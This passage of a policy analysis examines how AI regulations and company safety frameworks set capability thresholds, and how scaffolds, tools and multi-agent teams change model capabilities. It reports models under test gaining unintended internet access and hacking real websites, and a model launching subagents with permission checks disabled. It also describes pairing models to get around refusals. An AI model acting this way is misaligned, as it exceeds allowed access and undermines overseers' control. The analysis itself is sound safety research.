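The European Commission can also put individual models in the upper tier. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets it do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the Commission acknowledges that some models below the state-of-the-art threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability,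 or scaffolding".

This power lets the Commission consider a combination, but only case by case, and it can designate only a model. For the research assistant, it would have to designate one or more of the four models. The duties would then fall on the provider of each designated model, which may never have seen the scaffold. The company that assembled the assistant would have none of these duties unless it also provided a designated model.

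In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislators say that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may be needed then.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly addresses this problem. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in some other way. According to the European Parliament's note, the Commission had not requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, which leaves the Code as the main practical guide.

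Signatories with upper-tier models agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available when it runs. The Code lists access to tools, including other AI models, and interactions with other AI systems as sources of risk. When signatories test a model, they must try to bring out its full abilities, for example by adjusting the scaffold, the tools and the amount of computation it may use. Testing only the bare model would normally fall short of this requirement.

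These duties apply only to models in the upper tier. If the research assistant contained one model above 10²⁵ FLOP, that model's provider would have to consider how the model might work with tools and other models. If it instead contained four models, each at 0.4 of that threshold, no provider would have to do so. The Seveso rules on domino effects have the same limitation.

The Code also applies to each provider separately, requiring it to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission's legal analysis of these duties, is about who within a provider should hold them. When two providers' models work together, each provider may have a manager responsible for its own model while no one is responsible for the pair.

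### The case against counting training compute

Training compute was a better guide to a model's ability when nearly all gains came from pre-training. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link has weakened, citing OpenAI's o1 as an example of a model that reasons better by doing more computation for each answer. The AI Act's definition of training compute covers only activities that enhance a model before deployment, so it excludes this extra computation.

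A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it produces. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one that involves 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. Neither answer adds to the model's training total. But if the provider keeps the reasoning as private data and trains a model on it, the operations used to generate it count as training compute.

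Adding the computation from use to the total would create another error, because a chatbot that answers a billion easy questions would build up an enormous figure without becoming more capable. The amount of computation a model can use on one difficult task would be a better measure, but users and the companies that write scaffolds often control that amount, and the model's provider may not know it.

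A second difficulty is that better training methods keep reducing the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. A regulator who wants to cover all models above that level would have to keep lowering the threshold, while one who wants to examine only the most advanced models would have to raise it. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewed twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about a year and a half of growth.

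CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to using a single number. The Act originally regulated AI systems according to their context, regardless of the technology, and CERRE argues that compute thresholds departed significantly from this approach.

Defenders of the measure treat it as a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable way to choose which models deserve further scrutiny because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They add that compute rises with cost, so a high threshold spares most small developers. The Commission's guidelines call compute an imperfect proxy but prefer it for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

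Some errors in a compute threshold are acceptable if the regulator can correct them. Under the AI Act, a provider can contest the presumption that the threshold creates, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California's law gives regulators no comparable power to add individual models, so errors there are harder to correct.

The defence is persuasive for a large new model, since its developer has to plan and pay for the training run. It is much weaker for a combination of finished models, because connecting them requires no training run. A regulator who relies on compute then gets no early figure to check and no notification to prompt a closer look.

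Another proposal would replace the compute count with test results. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores from several benchmarks into a weighted total and compares it with a threshold based on a reference model. Unlike a count of training compute, these tests can be run on a model with its tools attached. But in a weighted total, low scores in some subjects offset high scores in others, so it could miss a system that is unremarkable on average but has two abilities that are dangerous together.

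## Company safety frameworks and what they count

The largest AI companies also set their own thresholds in safety frameworks. These thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than on its training compute, so they could in principle take its tools and partners into account. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve developers with such a framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Each company still decides whether its own models have reached a threshold.

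### What each company assesses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, has four thresholds, two of which concern the help a model could give to people who want chemical or biological weapons. The lower one covers significant help to someone with a basic technical background. The higher one covers a model that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon.

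The threshold for misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developer did not intend) depends on where the model is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive. The same model could meet this description when it helps train its successors but would not when it answers questions about railway timetables.

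The last threshold, for automated research, applies to Anthropic's models as a workforce. In the 2025 version, the lower of two research thresholds was the ability to do the job of one entry-level researcher. The threshold is now met if the models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much as two did before, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If the normal gain is ninefold a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold, because the gains of successive years multiply.

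This test covers every model, tool and scaffold that Anthropic's researchers use, because it measures their combined effect. A radiation meter similarly measures the total dose in a room without needing a list of the sources, but it can't measure sources that haven't arrived yet. Anthropic tries to allow for this limitation by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dates from April 2025, and OpenAI confirmed in May 2026 that it remains the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The unit of assessment is a deployment, which may be a model, a system of agents used only inside the company, or an older model with significant new features. OpenAI assesses any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its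 existing safeguards do not address. The highest cybersecurity threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", so the tools are part of the definition.

OpenAI tends to announce its findings model by model. In August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets capability levels for "frontier AI models". On its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company promises to look for those levels throughout a model's lifecycle. The framework's unit is the single model, and tools matter mainly through how the company tests that model.

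| Company | Main unit | When the company must look again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its models in their actual deployments; for research, all of them together | Every three to six months, and when a model is significantly more capable |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment, including agents | When a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold |
| Google DeepMind | A frontier model | Throughout the model's lifecycle |

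None of the three has a rule for adding one company's model to another's.

### Fourfold growth or six months

Anthropic once had a numerical rule for changes that accumulate. Until February 2026, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met this description if its effective compute had grown fourfold in areas relevant to the risks, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

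Effective compute combines the amount of training with its quality. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute, whether the gain came from more chips or better methods. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better prompts or scaffolding.

The baseline was the most important part of the rule. Suppose Anthropic fully assesses one model and then releases four more within six months, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before:

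| Model | Gain over the previous model | Gain since the last full assessment | New full assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.5× | 1.5× | No |
| Third | 1.5× | 2.25× | No |
| Fourth | 1.5× | 3.4× | No |
| Fifth | 1.5× | 5.1× | Yes |

If Anthropic had compared each model only with its predecessor, no release would have triggered the rule. The gains multiply, so they can be added on a logarithmic scale. Each step covers 0.29 of the distance to a fourfold increase on that scale, and four steps cover 1.17, which is more than the full distance. The calculation is therefore a sum of ratios for one developer's models over time. It catches a series of small releases, just as Ireland's three-year forestry rule caught planting in instalments.

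The six-month condition covered improvements that a count of training compute misses. People can make an old model more dangerous without further training by learning to write better prompts and scaffolds for it. Anthropic used elapsed time to account for these improvements because it had no way to estimate their size, so six months counted the same whether or not there had been a breakthrough in scaffolds.

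Anthropic counted the two conditions separately. A model with 3.4 times the effective compute after five months had reached 0.88 of the compute limit and 0.83 of the time limit, a total of 1.71, but did not need a full assessment. To add the two figures, Anthropic would have needed a common unit for training and elicitation, which it said it was still looking for. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could still order an assessment when a model had reached neither limit.

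The first version of the policy, from 2023, set the interval between tests at three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it once finished its tests three days late because its staff were still improving the elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. Frequent tests leave less time for small changes to build up, but a hurried test may miss what the model can do.

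The other two companies started with similar rules. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first version, in May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew 1.5 times at each step after the last test, it would have passed OpenAI's threshold at the second step, Anthropic's at the fourth and Google DeepMind's at the fifth.

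### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The internal models include, at a minimum, any that do fully autonomous research on a large scale.

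Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy sets no numerical threshold for this. An analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, counts as a public analysis. If every small release comes with one, the baseline rises each time, and a series of small releases may never trigger the requirement for a separate analysis.

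The regular report makes up for much of this, because it covers all the public models however small the latest gain was. But each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and reports may be six months apart. A new scaffold that appears just after that date could go unexamined for about seven months, unless a more capable model arrives in the meantime.

Crossing a threshold also has less definite consequences than it once did. Under the first policy, according to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not implement the required safeguards. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following by itself.

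OpenAI's second framework also doesn't use a multiple of compute. It covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain, and more generally any deployment that might reach a threshold. The general test considers how close a model is to a threshold instead of how much it has changed since the last assessment. A long series of small, expected gains should therefore eventually trigger the test, provided someone at OpenAI notices that the total has become large.

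Google DeepMind adopted alert thresholds in version 2.0 of its safety framework. Its testers set these far enough below the level of concern that a model should not reach that level before the next round of tests. This margin can allow for a new tool as well as more training, but only if it is larger than the capability gain from the tool.

### Testing a model with its tools

All three companies rely mainly on elicitation to deal with combinations. The tester measures the model and its tools together, instead of scoring them separately and adding the scores. The result reflects whatever each tool contributes, and it can reveal a conjunctive hazard if the tester combines the right parts.

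Anthropic set out the method in most detail in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal a model or bypass its safeguards, so they had to test a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to forecast informally how much the results would rise with more training and better elicitation before the next full assessment. In version 3.4, Anthropic leaves out these instructions and promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk.

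OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the best scaffolds available at the time, and treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework similarly added scaffolds to its tests to assess the systems people were likely to build with the model.

Anthropic admitted that some evaluations in the first year of its safety policy lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models' abilities. But both techniques are well known and easy to use, and a tester who leaves them out may also miss a more elaborate scaffold.

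A more recent example is the biology testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results at length. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools, so better software might remove some of the shortfall without any change to the model.

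Testers also need to know which tools a model actually has. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that models under test had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. Those tests therefore ran on a different configuration from the one the company believed it was assessing.

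### Other companies' models and later tools

Elicitation covers only the scaffold the tester has built by the day of the test. An attacker can use a scaffold published a year later, or pass part of the work to a rival company's model or an open-weight model.

How much this matters depends on what the second model contributes. Suppose Anthropic tests a version of a model that refuses nothing and finds it well below a threshold. An attacker then pairs the released version with a weaker open model that answers the questions the released version refuses. The pair should be no more capable than the tested version, which could have answered those questions itself. But the pair could be more capable if the second model has an ability that the first lacks, such as specialised knowledge of proteins.

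The assurance also fails when a model is already above a threshold and its safety depends on refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with the same weights. Fable, the public form, has stricter safeguards. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. An attacker could try to get around Fable's safeguards by asking it for the steps that look harmless and asking an open model for the steps Fable refuses. Testing the capabilities of either model alone would not measure how well this works.

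Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors in one situation, when it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Other companies' models then count as a reason to think that Claude adds little danger. The policy does not require Anthropic to assess whether somebody could use those models together with Claude, although a Risk Report could discuss this under its general heading for other relevant factors.

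### Agents in two system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, separately assesses the model's use of tools. Anthropic tested it as an agent in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and in settings where it operates a computer, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. A test of chat answers alone would not have covered these requests, because the danger lies in the actions the model takes with tools.

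The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, treats groups of agents differently. Its section on multi-agent work, which includes a programming benchmark and a comparison of scaffolds for several agents, is in the chapter on general capabilities. The chapter on catastrophic risk has headings for chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and alignment, but none for groups of agents. Some of the tests in that chapter may have used several agents, but the card's structure still presents teamwork as a measure of usefulness and applies the thresholds to the model rather than to groups of agents.

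The same card shows that the model sometimes forms groups outside planned multi-agent tests. Anthropic's internal monitoring found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched subagents (helper copies that do part of a task) with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic says the aim was to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own.

### What outside reviewers have said

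Much of the outside criticism concerns who makes the judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version of the company's framework, finds it improved overall but still dependent on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This matters particularly for combinations, because a company that chooses its own scaffold also decides how thoroughly to test them.

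Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about small increments. He thinks most of Anthropic's threshold decisions turn out well, but that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. Each new model is modestly better than the last, and he doubts that this method would identify in advance the one that finally crosses a threshold. The old fourfold rule would not have solved this problem, because it determined when to test rather than what result was too high, but it did give outsiders a number to check.

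He also disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. But METR estimated only AI's contribution, while version 3.4 of the policy requires the overall rate of progress to double compared with earlier rates. If AI tools doubled the pace while other causes halved it, the overall rate would stay the same and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. METR's estimate is therefore strong evidence that the company's models together have a large effect, but it doesn't settle whether they meet the policy's definition.

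The August report itself comes closest to a formal sum. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model performs in a given context. As Mowshowitz explains, it defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after safeguards. Anthropic divides the total into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The contribution of each is:

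probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts this as a matter of accounting but says he does not know how anyone would calculate the sum or use it. Anthropic states its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which a reader cannot add up. A chemical inspector who doubts a Seveso total can check it by weighing the tanks.

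Mowshowitz also passes on an objection from the AI researcher Nate Soares that an AI that carelessly launches many subagents can cause harm without being misaligned in Anthropic's sense. The report counts a computation as misaligned only if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This part of the assessment excludes honest mistakes. In the same month, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes for the group. Under the report's definition, those quirks would not count toward the total unless at least one agent's computation was objectionable in itself.

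## What AI models, tools and scaffolds can do together

When a company tests a model with its tools, the result is for one arrangement of software. Researchers have begun to measure how much the result changes with a different scaffold or more agents, mostly on harmless tasks such as puzzle games, financial research and programming. In some experiments, the arrangement mattered more than the amount of reasoning the model did. In others, adding agents made the results much worse.

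### One model in two setups

The clearest measurements of a scaffold's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not just on the share of games completed.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with an adapted one. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the test's organisers, ARC Prize, covers the previous version of the model and describes the two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record of the game when that gets too long,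 which is called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the software around a model can lower its score. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent on the benchmark. It found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each time from a list of recent moves and a few brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

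OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found the same effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
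| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The model scored far higher with the adapted setup and no reasoning effort than with the standard setup and maximum effort. If a regulator had set a threshold at 90 per cent, the model would have crossed it at every effort setting with the adapted setup but never with the standard one. The adapted runs cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the standard runs at maximum effort. In the adapted runs, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

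The memory software added between 36 and 80 points to GPT-6 Astra's scores, a range that is partly explained by the maximum score of 100. It added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. The software cannot play the games by itself, and its contribution varies, so a regulator who wanted to give it its own ratio, to be added to the model's, would have no single figure to use.

The setup can also change which model comes first. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8 per cent on that setup and 97.5 per cent with an adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, just behind GPT-6.2. The list does not include the setup, but its figures for the OpenAI and Google models match their scores with an adapter.

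The adapted setup arguably adds nothing to the model and only restores a memory that OpenAI trained it to use. ChatGPT already keeps the model's reasoning in this way. On this reading, which is fair, the standard score underestimated one component, and the adapted score is weak evidence about combinations. That makes little practical difference to a threshold, because an evaluator who relied on the standard setup would still have put the model in the wrong tier. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, since the standard setup compares models on equal terms and the adapted one shows what each can do with its provider's own software.

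Outsiders can build scaffolds too. Strands Agents, an open-source project that makes them, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its scaffold, while ARC Prize lists the model at 30.16 per cent. The developers reported this figure for their own product, and they may have used different games from ARC Prize. If the figure is even roughly right, developers without access to the model's weights more than tripled its score with a scaffold that anyone can download.

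A model can also make its own tools. In another of ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' movements, and compare its predictions with what happened. An inventory made before the test would have listed only one tool, the ability to run code. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, and does not compare them directly with those of its human testers, who had no such help.

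### Teams of agents

A team of five agents might beat one agent simply because it does five times as much work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. They gave teams and single agents the same instructions, the same tools and the same limit on total steps, and tested 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks.

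They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, every agent discusses the task with every other. A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents talk to one another. The table gives the average change in score relative to a single agent:

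| Benchmark | Type of task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
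| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On the financial tasks, single agents averaged 34.9 per cent and centralised teams 63.1 per cent. On PlanCraft, single agents scored 56.8 per cent and centralised teams 28.2 per cent. If a rule set its threshold at 50 per cent on each benchmark, then with the same models and budget, only the centralised team would exceed it on the financial tasks, and only the single agent would exceed it on PlanCraft.

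The logs show that a single agent doing financial research followed one line of enquiry after another and covered too little ground, whereas a team could pursue several at once and combine its findings. Making an object in PlanCraft takes only a few steps, which have to happen in order: look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object. The teams split this into artificial jobs. One agent researched the recipe, although looking it up was instantaneous, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between them used up effort that a single agent would have spent on the task.

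More broadly, Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make the results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there was less room for improvement and coordination still used resources. Teams also struggled with tasks that involved many tools, because each agent had only a share of the budget for learning and using them. The statistical model behind these patterns explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement of agents for 87 per cent of the configurations held back to test it.

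In the study, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams, whose coordinator could catch mistakes, by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so a single task changed its score by 5 points. The models date from 2025, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each configuration used only one model, so the experiment measured the benefit of dividing up the work but not of combining models with different skills.

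The equal budget also limits what a safety regulator can learn from the experiment. It is the right way to test whether teamwork helps, and it gives a good estimate of how efficient teams are. But a company or an attacker can give a team ten times as much computation as one agent, and a team that wastes half of it may still do more than the agent could alone. The experiment therefore gives a poor estimate of the most that a large team could achieve.

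Cost limits the size of agent teams to some extent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which covers teams of agents that build web applications, reports that tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total use grew throughout. This result concerns expense, not success, so it suggests where an operator trying to save money would stop adding agents, though one with a larger budget could add more.

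### Pools of different models

Different models may succeed at different tasks. Suppose three models can each solve 30 per cent of a set of problems, and their successes are independent. Between them, they will solve 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, of the problems. This is the same formula as independent action for chemicals. If all three solve the same problems, the combined figure is still 30 per cent. Models trained on similar text probably fall somewhere in between.

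The higher figure is useful only if somebody can tell which answer is right. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, so one correct proof among many failed attempts is enough. With business plans, which a computer can't check in the same way, a user who gets three conflicting answers may be no better off.

The published results are mixed. In 2024 Wang and colleagues combined several open-weight models in a scheme called Mixture-of-Agents, in which models improve on one another's answers over several rounds. The combination scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the individual models, scored 57.5 per cent. A year later, Li and colleagues scored more than 6 points higher than the mixture by using repeated answers from its best model alone. Much of the gain had apparently come from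 making several attempts, and including weaker models had lowered the score. Both studies measured general helpfulness, using models that are now well out of date.

ARC Prize's 2026 contest provides more recent evidence that good engineering can partly make up for a smaller model. According to Faisal, a group called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 section with 72.6 per cent, and the winning programs are open source and run offline. The winning score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's on the standard setup. The comparison is loose because the contest may have used different games and the entrants designed their systems for this one test. Those systems may be useless for anything else.

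The choice of model still matters when a scaffold is used. Kim and colleagues found that average scores rose with the general ability of the underlying model in all five arrangements. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, concentrating on models because an AI system typically has one large model at its core. But they warn that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities overlooks what present models could do when combined with smaller, specialised tools, and they advise developers to test how capabilities and models interact.

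Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt provided direct evidence in 2024 that such tests are necessary. They showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself.

### Spera's theorem

All these results come from particular models and tasks. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves more generally that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is unsafe. The proof requires only three capabilities.

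A common way to map a system's capabilities is a directed graph, in which each capability is a point and an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough to provide v. Spera instead uses a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points at once. Each arrow, called a hyperarc, is a pair (S, T), where S is a set of prerequisites and T is a set of results. A hyperarc fires only when everything in S is present, and then adds everything in T.

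The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that A eventually leads to. To find it, start with A, fire every hyperarc whose prerequisites are all present, add the results and repeat until nothing new appears. In mathematical terms, cl(A) is the smallest set that contains A and also contains T whenever it contains all of S. Spera illustrates the method with an agent that books a trip to Paris. At the start it can only read the customer's request and look up the customer's profile:

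| Round | Prerequisites | New capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Reading the request; customer profile | 2 |
| 1 | Reading the request | Flight search; hotel search; visa check | 5 |
| 2 | Profile, flight search and hotel search | Finding the best price | 6 |
| 3 | Best price and visa check | Flight booking | |
| | Best price | Hotel booking | 8 |
| 4 | Both bookings | Itinerary | |
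| | Flight booking | Travel insurance | |
| | Hotel booking | Local activities | 11 |
| 5 | Both bookings and insurance | Discounted package | 12 |

An agent that could only read the request would reach four capabilities, getting as far as the two searches and the visa check. An agent that had only the profile would stay at one, while an agent with both would reach all twelve.

To define safety, Spera chooses a set F of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F. The theorem states that the union of two safe sets is not always safe, and the proof is a single example. There are three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden. The only hyperarc has u₁ and u₂ as its prerequisites and f as its result:

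cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Two AI agents with different capabilities can each be safe alone but reach an unsafe result together. This is a conjunctive hazard, like mixing bleach and ammonia.

An ordinary graph cannot represent this. Every arrow in it starts from one capability, so anything that can be reached from A and B together can be reached from A or B alone. The closure of the union is therefore the union of the two closures, and if neither closure contains f, their union doesn't either. In the example, an arrow from u₁ to f would wrongly mean that u₁ is dangerous alone, but leaving it out would make f unreachable. Spera acknowledges that the designer could add an artificial point that stands for "u₁ and u₂ together", but the designer would first have to know that the pair was dangerous.

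An assessor could use the hypergraph to check groups of agents. Any subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe, so the assessor only needs to list the minimal unsafe sets, those that become safe if any one capability is removed. The example has only one, {u₁, u₂}. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include every member of a listed set. The assessor would draw up the list once and check each new group against it.

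This differs from a sum of ratios. Suppose an assessor gives u₁ and u₂ a ratio of 0.5 each. The pair correctly reaches 1, but so do two agents that each have u₁ but not u₂, which are harmless in this example. If the ratios were 0.4, the sum would miss the dangerous pair and still count three copies of u₁ as dangerous.

### What the theorem leaves open

The main proof is correct but mathematically modest. Spera says the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that logicians and computer-security researchers have long known of the same effect. The proof shows that a dangerous combination is possible in principle but does not indicate how many real ones exist.

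Two of the paper's other claims are wrong. The first is a theorem that the closure has diminishing returns, so that two capabilities together add no more than the sum of what each adds alone. The counterexample contradicts this, because u₁ and u₂ each give a closure of one capability on their own, but together they give three. The second is a performance guarantee for a shortcut for choosing which capabilities to add, which fails because Spera bases it on this theorem.

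The paper also wrongly describes the task of deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set as coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. A simple method is to compute the closure of the set, then compute it again with each member removed in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven quick calculations. Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is difficult, because there can be an enormous number of them. These mistakes do not affect the main theorem, but they matter to anyone who plans to use the paper's practical methods.

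As a further simplification, an agent in the model either has a capability or lacks it, and a hyperarc always works when its prerequisites are present. PlanCraft shows that agents with all the necessary abilities can still fail to combine them, so in this respect the closure overstates the danger. But it understates the danger if the assessor has left out a hyperarc, which is most likely for combinations nobody has thought of.

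### How common conjunctive dependencies are

To test whether the theorem describes real systems, Spera examined 900 records of AI agents and planners using several tools, from two public benchmarks. A dependency is conjunctive if a step needs two or more earlier results together. For example, an agent sending a meeting invitation may need both a free time from a calendar and an address from a contact list.

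| Benchmark | Records | Share with a conjunctive dependency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 500 | 47.4% | 43.1–51.8% |
| TaskBench DAG | 400 | 36.5% | 31.9–41.3% |
| Both | 900 | 42.6% | 39.4–45.8% |

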